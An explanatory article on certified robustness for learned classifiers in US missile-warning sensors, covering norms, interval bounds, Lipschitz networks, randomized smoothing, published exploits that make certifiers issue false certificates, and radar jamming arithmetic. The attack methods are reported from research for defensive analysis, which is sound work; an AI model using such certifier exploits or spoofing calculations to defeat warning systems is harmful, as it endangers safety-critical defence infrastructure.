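# Certified robustness and physical sensor spoofing in missile warning

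## Missile warning sensors, learned classifiers and the idea of a certificate

Missile warning means detecting a missile launch, estimating where the missile will land and alerting the people who must respond. The United States does this with infrared satellites, ground radars, data-processing centres and several levels of human assessment.

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories such as "missile" and "forest fire". In machine learning, a robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated mathematical distance of the one it received. Researchers want these proofs because small deliberate changes to an input can make an otherwise accurate classifier answer wrongly, and testing cannot rule out a change that nobody tried.

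Certified robustness and physical sensor spoofing are both relevant when a learned classifier, which gets its rules from training examples rather than from a programmer, processes data from a missile warning sensor. Militaries were deceiving radars and infrared sensors by physical means long before anyone trained a classifier on the data. How much a certificate helps against such deception today depends on what it covers and where the classifier sits in the warning chain.

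### From launch to assessment

An intercontinental missile can reach a target anywhere in the world in less than 30 minutes, according to *Bolt Out of the Blue* by Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley (War on the Rocks, 2018). Its engines burn for only about the first three to five minutes. During the burn, the exhaust plume is bright enough in the infrared for a satellite to detect it from geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. Detection usually comes within a minute or so of launch, once the missile has climbed above any thick cloud. Day (2026), in *A riddle, wrapped in a mystery, inside a payload container*, describes the first generation of American warning satellites as large spinning cylinders, each with a telescope that pointed off its axis and swept across the face of the Earth and slightly beyond with every turn. A plume that appeared in successive sweeps produced a line of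 points, from which the ground station could plot the missile's path. Most of the infrared signal disappears when the engines stop.

On the ground, software and operators turn the satellite data into an event report. A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, describes this stage in detail and is public in redacted form. Hayes (2026) examines the redacted text in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* and cautions that newer procedures may have replaced the instruction. Under the instruction, a control station at Buckley in Colorado combines data from the satellites into reports of each event's type, location, time and heading. Two satellites that see the same plume from different angles can fix its position in three dimensions.

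The exact time this takes is not public. Strategic Command blacked out its measures of effectiveness, which according to Hayes cover things like the delay between a sensor's data coming in and the report reaching its users. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), a Space Force profile of an officer at Buckley, describes timelines that shrink from minutes to seconds once tracks begin to fill the screens. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) gives an operator less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning, but that figure comes from the fictional scene that opens the article, so it is at best a guide to the order of magnitude.

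Ground radars detect the missile later because the curve of the Earth hides it at first. On a sphere of radius R, a radar has a line of sight to an object at height h only within a ground distance of R × arccos(R / (R + h)). For R = 6,371 kilometres and h = 1,000 kilometres, that distance is about 3,400 kilometres. If the radar is 3,000 kilometres in front of the target on a 10,000-kilometre flight, the missile covers some 3,600 kilometres before the radar can detect it. If the whole flight takes 30 minutes at a steady ground speed, that is about eleven minutes after launch. These numbers are generic. Real radars stand at various distances from what they protect (Hayes lists sites in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England), and a missile from a submarine near the coast leaves far less time. By this point there is no plume to detect, and the radar receives echoes from warheads,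 the spent upper stage, fragments and any decoys.

People assess the reports at every stage. Operators at Buckley release an event report or hold it back. Another team correlates the event with other information and advises the commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace defence command, who validates and characterises any attack on North America for both governments. The United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles before an attack can destroy them. This allows about 30 minutes, of which the launch sequence takes at least five. Detection, assessment, the call to the president and the president's decision have to fit into the remaining time, which Falcone and colleagues put at 25 minutes. In the generic flight above, waiting for the radar takes more than two fifths of those 25 minutes.

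Strategic Command's instruction divides the warning task into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out an event such as a launch from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means working out whether the event threatens American interests (in missile defence the word usually means telling warheads from decoys), and notification means passing the result to command centres. Each role has a rate of anomalous reports, which Strategic Command believes can be adjusted but never reduced to zero. For instance, a lower brightness threshold catches fainter plumes but also more glare, and the same trade-off applies to a learned classifier.

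The main safeguard against anomalous reports is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a report with two independent sources that work on different physical principles. For a missile launch, the two are normally infrared and radar, and Strategic Command grades each by the share of a threat area it covers, with green for 75 percent or more. Nuño and Standley instead pair infrared with sensors that detect nuclear explosions, because they are concerned with whether an attack is nuclear. Two infrared satellites do not count as dual phenomenology, however good their combined picture, because anything that looks hot to one will also look hot to the other.

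Requiring both systems to agree reduces false reports but misses more real launches. Suppose each system gives a false report on 1 percent of occasions and detects 90 percent of real launches, and that their errors are unrelated. Both then give a false report together on only 0.01 percent of occasions, but both detect a real launch only 81 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for at least one of them. Nuño and Standley describe the same problem in nuclear detonation detection, where software that waits for several sensors to agree can miss a real event. Insiders call this "the silent sensor syndrome". The combined figures hold only if the errors are unrelated. That assumption is reasonable for natural causes, because solar glare in a satellite's telescope does not produce a radar echo, but it fails against an adversary who tries to deceive both systems at once.

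### The satellites in late 2026

The United States is replacing its older missile warning satellites with a new generation. The Defense Support Program, whose spinning satellites Day describes, launched 23 spacecraft between 1970 and 2007. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the final two took part in a US Space Command exercise in early September 2026. The Space Force then moved them to a graveyard orbit above the geosynchronous belt and announced their retirement on 1 October.

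That leaves the Space-Based Infrared System, or SBIRS, as the core of the fleet. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's acquisition arm, describes it as six main geosynchronous satellites and several sensors in highly elliptical orbits, which give a better view of the far north. SBIRS began launching in 2011, according to *Space Force Just Retired the Satellites That Watched for World War III* (Rabie, 2026). Its successor is Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared. In *FY27 Space Budget Hearing*, Ainsworth (2026), the acting head of space acquisition, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that the first of the new geosynchronous satellites was ready and that the Space Force planned to launch it that year. In October, Rabie still wrote that the new satellites could launch within the next year.

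The Space Force has also cut the programme's planned geosynchronous satellites from three to two. In April 2026 it proposed cancelling the two polar satellites, for which congressional committees had just added $474 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Proposes Canceling Polar Missile Warning Program*. The longer-term plan is to put many more satellites in lower orbits. By July 2025 the first launch to medium orbit had slipped to spring 2027, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The congressional auditor GAO reports plans for at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, with missions that include missile warning and tracking. A fleet of that size would produce far more data than operators could inspect frame by frame, which is a major reason to use machine learning to process it.

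### Where a learned classifier would sit

A learned classifier could be used first in plume detection, where it would take a patch of infrared pixels over several frames and classify the source as a rocket or another heat source, such as a forest fire, a volcano or a jet's afterburner. Once a plume has been detected, a classifier could assign the missile a type based on its path and how its brightness changes as the stages burn. The type matters because under the 2011 instruction it prompts particular actions at the operational and strategic levels.

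Later in the flight, a classifier on radar data could try to tell warheads from decoys and debris by the way each object reflects and tumbles. The Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, which Combat Forces Command has accepted for operations, exists largely to make this distinction, whether or not it uses a learned classifier. Finally, a fusion model takes in infrared and radar data together and gives a single judgement on the event. This weakens dual phenomenology in one respect, because a fault in the model affects the reading of both sensors even though they still work on different physics.

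It is harder to tell how much of this the United States does, because little is documented. On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted new data-processing software for operational use, as part of a ground system called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). Space Operations Command, to which the squadron belonged, and Space Systems Command, which bought the software, both published accounts of the delivery. Between them they credit the software with better accuracy, longer tracking, faster detection and more automation, but neither account mentions AI or machine learning.

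That claim comes from the developer. In a press release the following month, SciTec (2025) quoted its executive director, Matt McHugh, as saying that the company was delivering "AI/ML throughout the stack" along with new image processing and signal detection, and that the system could now find more and stealthier threats sooner. McHugh did not say which steps use learned models or what those models decide. His phrase could describe a learned filter that removes sensor noise or a learned classifier that identifies the type of missile. The difference is important for a certificate because only the classifier outputs a category.

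Other public statements do not settle the matter. The AI section of Ainsworth's testimony covers sorting unidentified space objects, computer adversaries for orbital wargames and licences for a generative AI tool, but mentions no use in missile warning. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* makes a general vendor claim that AI processes satellite data in seconds and identifies changes that could indicate a threat. Because the field is so secret, an omission from a press release or testimony is weak evidence that a system does not exist. Judging by the public record up to late 2026, machine learning probably helps process American infrared warning data. A learned classifier may also decide missile type or threat, but nobody has documented one.

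Two years before the FORGE delivery, Falcone and colleagues wrote about machine learning in early warning as a future possibility. They expected it to reduce the amount of data operators had to handle, but worried about how to train it. Missile launches are rare, so developers would have to supplement the training data with simulations, which would depend on intelligence about other countries' missiles that may be wrong. A model trained too heavily on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. That would be an ordinary failure of a classifier outside its training data, with no adversary interfering, and a certificate does not address it.

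### Inputs, norms and certificates

A classifier takes sensor data as a list of numbers. An infrared patch of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 brightness values, and ten frames make 10,240. A radar echo is a list of samples of the signal's strength and phase over time. If x is the list and F is the classifier, then F(x) is the classifier's output, such as "missile".

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. To see why a slight change can be enough, suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 1,024 pixel values by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and answers "missile" if the total is above zero. Raising each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount increases the total by 1,024 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 1, which may be enough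 to carry it across zero. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.03. Deep neural networks are more complicated, but small changes that all push the output in the same direction add up in them too.

A statement about "slight" changes needs a measure of size. Take the three-number input (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and suppose an attacker turns it into (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). The change d is (0, 0.3, −0.4), and the three usual measures of it are:

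- L0, the number of entries that changed, which is 2. (Strictly this is not a norm, since doubling the change does not double the count.)
- L2, the square root of the sum of the squares, which is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L-infinity, the largest change in any single entry, which is 0.4.

The norms give different sizes for longer lists. The attack on the simple classifier has an L-infinity size of 0.01, an L0 size of 1,024 and an L2 size of 0.32. Changing one pixel by 0.32 gives the same L2 size, but an L0 size of 1 and an L-infinity size 32 times larger. A limit on L0 describes an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount, a limit on L-infinity describes one who can change every pixel slightly, and a limit on L2 describes one who can distribute a fixed amount of energy across the pixels in any way.

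With a measure in hand, a certificate at an input x is a proof of the following statement:

F(x + d) = F(x) for every d with ‖d‖ ≤ r

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change in the chosen norm, and r is the certified radius. The proof covers every change within that radius, including those no attacker has thought of yet. Testing can't guarantee this, because a tester can try a million altered inputs and still miss one that fools the classifier.

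The formula does not include the true answer, so a certificate can be valid even when F is wrong. If F classifies a forest fire as a missile, it may make the same mistake throughout the radius. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier both gets right and has a certificate for at a given radius. Each input has its own radius, and a change larger than that radius may or may not alter the answer.

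In operation, x is the input that arrived, and an attacker may already have altered it. The certificate is still useful because distance is the same in both directions. If the clean input lies within r of x, the classifier would have given the same answer to both. The reason to believe that the clean input is that close has to come from a threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker can do. The threat model also determines the perturbation set, which is the set of altered inputs that the certificate covers. The most common perturbation set is a ball of radius r, but it could also be all rotations of an image by up to ten degrees, or all versions of it with one block of pixels overwritten, provided that someone can carry out the proof.

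### Four kinds of spoofing

Spoofing here means any physical deception of a sensor. Falcone and colleagues use the word for false data that an intruder injects into a computer system, but physical deception has the same two aims they list, which are to hide real missiles and to fake others.

Jamming means transmitting radio energy into a radar's receiver. Noise jamming hides the real echo under noise, while deception jamming sends back altered copies of the radar's pulse to create false targets.

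A decoy is a real object or heat source made to look like a missile or a warhead, such as a light balloon that travels alongside a warhead in space.

Dazzling means shining a laser into an optical sensor so that some or all of its pixels saturate. A saturated pixel is at its highest possible reading and carries no further information.

A replay attack feeds a sensor or its data link genuine signals recorded earlier. The recorded values may all be authentic, but they are presented at the wrong time.

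An attacker who uses any of these methods changes what reaches the sensor or the data link, rather than searching for a small d to add to the list x. The resulting d can be large or small. With a replayed recording, it is unclear which clean input to measure the distance from. Do jamming, decoys, dazzling and replay fall inside any set of inputs that a proof can cover?

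## How a norm-bounded certificate is proved

Which inputs a proof can cover depends on how the proof works. A certificate has to cover all of its inputs in one calculation, because there are too many to check one by one. If an attacker can move each pixel of a 32-by-32 infrared patch up one brightness level, down one level or not at all, there are 3^1,024 possible patches, a number with 489 digits.

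For common networks, an exact calculation is possible in principle, but Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that it rarely helps in practice because the problem is NP-complete. This roughly means that every known algorithm can take impractically long as the network grows. Practical methods therefore overestimate how far an attacker can push the output, so their certificates are valid, but a missing certificate may only mean that the estimate was too rough. The three main methods are interval bound propagation, Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing.

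### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in a network with a range. Simple arithmetic turns the ranges of the inputs into a range for each neuron, then for the next layer, and finally for the output. Here is a toy network with two inputs, two neurons and one score:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

s = h₁ + h₂ − 1

ReLU, a standard step in neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A score above zero means "missile". For the input (0.8, 0.3), the neurons output 1.1 and 0.5, so the score is 0.6.

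If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. Their sum lies between 0.9 and 1.3, and their difference between 0.3 and 0.7. ReLU leaves both ranges unchanged because they are positive (it would turn a range from −0.2 to 0.3 into one from 0 to 0.3). The score is at least 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2 and at most 1.3 + 0.7 − 1 = 1.0. The score can't fall to zero, so the answer "missile" has an L-infinity certificate of radius 0.1.

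The true lowest score is 0.4, but the method's lower bound is 0.2. The lowest sum requires x₂ to be 0.2 and the lowest difference requires it to be 0.4. These can't both happen, but the ranges don't record that. For this input the method can therefore certify changes only up to 0.15, although the answer is safe up to 0.3. In a deep network, the gap between the computed bound and the true minimum tends to grow from layer to layer.

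*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) deals with the slack by training networks to keep the ranges narrow. The training procedure penalises the worst score that the intervals allow and gradually increases the permitted change. Computing the intervals takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, the method reached a certified accuracy of 32 percent against changes of up to 8/255 (eight brightness levels) in every value. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs with 1,000 classes, it reached 6 percent at 1/255, even after the pictures were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

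Newer verifiers use sloping linear bounds in place of flat intervals and split hard cases into smaller ones, which gives tighter results but takes longer. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the field's competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026).

### Lipschitz networks

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If a score has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance D changes the score by at most L × D. Suppose the score is 0.6 and L is 2. An attacker has to move the input by at least 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 to bring the score down to zero, so every smaller change is safe.

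With several classes, what counts is the margin between the highest score and the runner-up. An attacker can lower the winner and raise the runner-up at the same time. If the list of scores moves by an L2 distance D, the most damaging split is D/√2 on each of the two, which closes the margin by √2 × D. The certified radius is therefore

R = margin / (√2 × L)

A margin of 1.5 and an L of 1 give a radius of about 1.06. A large margin alone doesn't guarantee a large radius, because multiplying all the scores by ten makes both the margin and L ten times larger, which leaves the radius unchanged.

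The easy way to bound L is to multiply together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. In the toy network, the first layer stretches every change by √2, ReLU never stretches a change, and the last layer stretches a change by at most √2. The product is 2, which gives the radius of 0.3 calculated above. In this network, that radius happens to be the exact L2 distance at which the answer changes.

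In most networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is larger than the true constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the next multiplies x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 10. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer can stretch some change in its input by a factor of 10, so the product is 100, and the certified radius is a hundred times too small. The toy network avoids this because its first layer stretches all directions equally.

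Designers of Lipschitz networks build that property in by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. Each layer then has a constant of 1, so the product stays at 1 however deep the network is. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain these matrices. A penalty during training can make the weights approximately orthogonal. A formula can turn any set of trainable numbers into an orthogonal matrix. Or the training algorithm can start from an orthogonal matrix and move only to other orthogonal matrices. Training also has to enlarge the margins, because otherwise the certificates are correct but close to zero.

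Certification then takes a single run of the network, and the guarantee is deterministic. However, this approach restricts the choice of network design. Attention, the central operation in the transformers behind language models and many image models, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images. To certify a transformer for infrared data, a developer would have to replace its attention layers or use another certification method.

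### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer, because it never looks inside. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class that f most often returns for x + noise

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ, and independent for every entry of the input. Let pA be a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that f puts in the winning class, and pB an upper bound on the share in any other class. The answer of g then stays the same for every change with an L2 size below

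R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the area under the normal curve into a number of standard deviations from the mean. 99 percent of the area lies below 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.326 and, by symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.326. If σ = 0.5, pA is at least 0.99 and pB is at most 0.01, then R ≈ 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on x. With two classes, we know only that at least 99 percent of the cloud lies in the "missile" region. We don't know the region's shape, so we have to assume the worst one. If an attacker shifts the centre of the cloud by d, the worst region is the one that holds 99 percent of the original cloud but as little as possible of the shifted one. By an argument similar to the Neyman-Pearson lemma in statistics, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles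 to d. That boundary lies 2.33σ from x, so whatever the region's actual shape, the attacker has to shift the cloud by at least 2.33σ, or 1.16, before half of it leaves the region and "missile" loses its majority.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula can't be improved without more information about f. For any change larger than R, some classifier has the same shares at x but gives a different answer after the change, so nobody can certify a set larger than the L2 ball from the shares alone. The ball's shape therefore comes from the mathematics of Gaussian noise and may not resemble what an attacker can do.

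Nobody can compute the shares exactly for a neural network, so in practice they come from sampling:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies (100 in the paper) and pick the most common class.
2. Run f on a much larger number of fresh copies (100,000) and count how many fall in that class.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower confidence bound pA, and set pB = 1 − pA.
4. If pA is above one half, return the class and the radius, which simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise abstain.

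The confidence parameter α is the largest acceptable chance that the sampling produces a false certificate. Cohen and colleagues set it to 0.001 per certificate.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on pA is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which limits R to 3.8σ. With 200 copies the limit is 1.8σ. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) used only 200 because every copy required a run of a large language model. With 100,000 copies, certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Newer hardware is faster and the copies can run in parallel, but certification still takes many thousands of times as much computation as a single classification.

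An attacker can also exploit the abstentions, since an abstention might be enough to delay a warning. A change slightly smaller than R can bring the winning share down to just over one half. The smoothed classifier's answer is still the same in theory, but a sample of ordinary size can't establish a majority, so the procedure often abstains. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the majority stays clear.

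Noise also reduces accuracy. A network trained only on clean pictures does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues added noise during training. A newer approach puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, as the denoiser and credits them with the best results in earlier work. A larger σ permits larger radii but destroys more of the picture, and even a good denoiser can't restore what is lost.

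### From one norm to another

An L2 certificate covers changes up to a given total L2 size, while many questions about sensors concern the change in each pixel. If an attacker changes all d entries of the input by the same amount t, the L2 size of the change is t × √d. An L2 radius R therefore guarantees safety only up to R/√d per entry when every entry may change.

For the 32-by-32 patch, d is 1,024 and √d is 32, so the radius of 1.16 becomes 0.036 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about nine of 256 brightness levels. For ten frames, d is 10,240 and the guarantee falls to 0.011 per pixel, or about three levels. A full-size ImageNet picture has 150,528 entries, so an L2 radius of 1 covers less than one brightness level per entry.

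The same radius allows much larger changes in a few pixels. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, overwriting one pixel is a change of at most 1, which is within a radius of 1.16. Overwriting two pixels can be a change of √2, or about 1.41, which exceeds that radius.

An L-infinity radius of 0.1 also covers every change with an L2 size of 0.1, because no single entry can change by more than the L2 size of the whole change. It covers some changes with a much larger L2 size, as long as no entry changes by more than 0.1. The radius of 8/255 that Gowal and colleagues certified on CIFAR-10 includes changes with an L2 size of up to 1.7.

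Conversion is less wasteful when the attacker controls only part of the input. Li studied a network intrusion detector in which an attacker can directly set 14 to 27 of the features, depending on the dataset. With noise added only to those features, a limit of 0.05 per feature requires an L2 radius of 0.05 × √14 ≈ 0.19 in the 14-feature case. The certificate then doesn't cover any change to the other features. A sensor designer could do the same only with firm reason to believe that the attacker can't alter certain pixels or channels.

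### Certified accuracy in 2026

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) ranks randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the best current methods against L2 changes. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained the largest Lipschitz networks so far, with up to two billion parameters, in *LipNeXt*. They replaced convolutions with shifts of the image, which preserve lengths exactly, and used a training algorithm that moves between orthogonal matrices.

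| Source and method | Test images | L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | ImageNet | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | ImageNet | 3.0 | 12% | 44% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
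| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz | ImageNet | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz | ImageNet | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, smoothing from 2019 has a higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt, the two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network. The comparison isn't quite even, because the smoothing figures come from a sample of 500 images and have the small chance of error that α allows. Each smoothing certificate also needs 100,000 runs of the network, while LipNeXt needs one.

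A later paper, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), reports a certified accuracy of 81 percent on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3, compared with 29 percent for the best earlier method in its comparison. That L1 radius guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.054 on these images. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all the entries, so a change spread over many entries is much larger in L1 than in L2. The method is fast because it uses a linear approximation of the network around each input, so the result is a proof about the network itself only if the calculation also bounds the approximation error.

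All these radii are tiny compared with the L2 size of a whole picture. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, puts the L2 size of a CIFAR-10 input at about 29, which is 207 times the paper's certified radius of 0.141. Since L2 is the square root of energy, a certified change has at most about 1/43,000 of the picture's energy. If ImageNet pictures have similar pixel values, their L2 size is around 200, and a radius of 1 is half a percent of that.

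In missile warning, the size of the signal limits the certified radius even more tightly. Suppose a distant plume fills a single pixel, with a brightness of 1 on a background of 0. Erasing it changes the image by 1 in L2 norm. If a classifier correctly labels the patch "missile" with the plume and "no missile" without it, the certified balls around the two patches can't overlap, so their radii add up to at most 1, however good the certification method is. A certified radius of 1.16 for either patch would prove that the classifier gives both the same label. For a plume with a brightness of 0.2, the two radii add up to at most 0.2, or 0.63 if the plume appears in all ten frames.

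Smoothing is also poorly suited to faint plumes. Cohen and colleagues note that a larger picture of the same object tolerates more noise because its content is spread over more pixels, but a distant plume may remain a point even in a larger picture. With σ = 0.5, about 23 of the 1,023 empty pixels in a frame would look at least as bright as a plume of brightness 1. Combining frames would help, but a designer would probably still have to use a much smaller σ, which shrinks the certified radius.

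### Errors in code, rounding and training

A theorem about certificates doesn't guarantee that the program applying it is correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws that an attacker could exploit in a certifier for Lipschitz networks that Leino and colleagues had published in 2021.

The most dramatic error came from a safeguard against dividing by zero. The program added a billionth to the length of a vector when estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant, which measures how far the layer can stretch its input. This is harmless for ordinary weights, but it makes the estimate far too low when the weights are very small. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, while doubling those in the next. The changes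 cancel out, so the network was as fragile as before, but the certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 percent at an L2 radius of 1.58. Using changes within that radius, standard attacks then fooled the network on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which had been certified as robust.

Another flaw was that the program certified an answer at any radius if all the scores were equal, although a tie is the least stable answer possible. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces a tie. The remaining flaw was a rounding error that reduced the Lipschitz constants of networks with extremely small weights to zero, which made every answer look safe at any radius.

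Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. The new certifier uses exact fractions and approaches the Lipschitz constant from above, so stopping early can only make a certificate smaller, whereas the old program approached it from below and could certify too large a radius even without bugs. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, the new program certified 95.74 percent of test images at a radius of 0.3, only 0.02 points fewer than the old one. But it handles only simple, fully connected networks. On CIFAR-10, computing the constants took 19 hours, and certified accuracy was 36 percent at a radius of 0.141. LipNeXt has since reached 81.7 percent at that radius, the strongest published result, but its code has not been checked as thoroughly.

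Even the verified certifier left a gap, because its proof treats the network's own arithmetic as exact, while real computers round their results. In normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of around a millionth, and none for test images at the usual radii. He then acted as an attacker who supplies the weights, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. These changes cancel in exact arithmetic, but on a computer, rounding the large numbers loses the small differences that decide the answer. The altered MNIST network kept an accuracy of 98.33 percent, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, at least 24 of them falsely. The same attack on a CIFAR-10 network produced at least 370 false certificates, 7.9 percent of the total.

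Murray's remedy is to calculate how much rounding could shift the scores and subtract that from the margin. This reduces the share of certified images only slightly on five of his six test networks. On the CIFAR-10 network, the share falls from 46 to 19 percent, or to 33 percent with extra measurements before deployment. The method certifies no images for networks that run in a 16-bit number format. Engineers like such formats for their speed, and Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in one.

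Most of these exploits require someone to tamper with the weights or supply a doctored network, whereas a spoofer deceives the sensor from outside. The defence is to control where the network comes from and to check the certifier as carefully as the classifier. A spoofer does not need these exploits if the physical change exceeds the certified radius. Even a correct certificate does not rule out spoofing, because an input that an attacker has already altered can also receive one, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*.

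Two networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in how many inputs a verifier can certify. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.057 percentage points. At an L-infinity radius of 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54 percent of the 100 test images it checked per network, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks. Networks that detect frost in images of Mars varied less, by up to 11.8 points.

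Le and Cao conclude that many published improvements, including LipNeXt's, are unconvincing because they are smaller than this random variation. This conclusion goes further than their experiment supports. They trained their networks in the ordinary way, without trying to make certification easier, and the variation was greatest at radii where about half the certificates fail. Lipschitz networks trained for large margins may vary much less, but the 11 papers that Le and Cao surveyed give no confidence intervals that would show whether they do.

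Because of the seed, one network's certified accuracy is a poor prediction of another's, even with the same design and data, though each individual certificate remains just as valid. Choosing the best seed isn't a reliable fix. On MNIST, the networks that did well on one half of the test images also did well on the other half, but on the Mars pictures the correlation between halves was as low as 0.31. An operator who retrains a warning classifier, for example after a new missile enters service, would have to measure its certified accuracy again.

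## How jamming, decoys, dazzling and replay change a classifier's input

Comparing an attack with a certified radius requires the change d, which is the classifier's input under attack minus the input it would have received without the attack. Engineers compare energies in decibels, where +10 dB means ten times as much energy, +20 dB a hundred times as much, and −20 dB a hundredth. Energy is the square of L2 size, so 20 dB is a factor of ten in L2 size.

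### Noise jamming

The change d in a classifier's input is easiest to calculate for noise jamming, because radio signals add up in a radar's antenna. A classifier that would have received an echo s plus receiver noise n instead receives s + n + j, where j is the jamming. Subtracting the first input from the second gives d = j, so the energy of d is the jamming energy that enters the receiver.

The standard measure of its strength is the jamming-to-signal ratio, or J/S. For a jammer that travels with the target, USAFA ECE's *Jammer / J/S Explorer*, a teaching tool from the US Air Force Academy, gives the formula

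J/S = 4π × Pj × Gj × R² / (Pt × Gt × σ)

Pj and Gj are the jammer's power and antenna gain, Pt and Gt are the radar's, σ measures how strongly the target reflects, and R is the distance between target and radar. USAFA ECE's *Electromagnetic Attack* explains that the R² arises because the echo makes a round trip while the jamming travels one way. The radar's signal weakens with the square of the distance in each direction, so echo power falls with the fourth power of R, while jamming power falls only with the square.

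Suppose a classifier has a certified radius of 0.1 times the echo's norm. A change of that size has a hundredth of the echo's energy, which corresponds to a jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) of −20 dB. At a J/S of +20 dB, the jammer adds a signal with ten times the echo's norm, or 100 times the certified radius. J/S has to fall by a factor of 10,000 to reach −20 dB. Because J/S varies with the square of the range, the range has to shrink by a factor of 100. If J/S is +20 dB at 3,000 kilometres, the certificate starts to apply at 30 kilometres.

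The radar itself recovers much earlier, at the burn-through range, where it can detect the target again despite the jamming. According to USAFA ECE, a modern pulse-Doppler radar (one that also measures speed) can still track a target at a J/S of about +10 dB, which in this example happens at about 950 kilometres. Between 950 and 30 kilometres, the classifier may well give the right answer, but there is no proof that it will.

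A jammer that must cover ten times the radar's bandwidth, perhaps because the radar keeps changing frequency, puts only a tenth of its power into the receiver's band. This lowers J/S to +10 dB, still 32 times the certified radius. A target that reflects a tenth as much raises J/S by 10 dB. If the jammer stays at a fixed distance while the missile approaches, the jamming stays constant and the echo grows as the inverse fourth power of the missile's range, so the same 40 dB requires only a tenfold reduction in range, to 300 kilometres.

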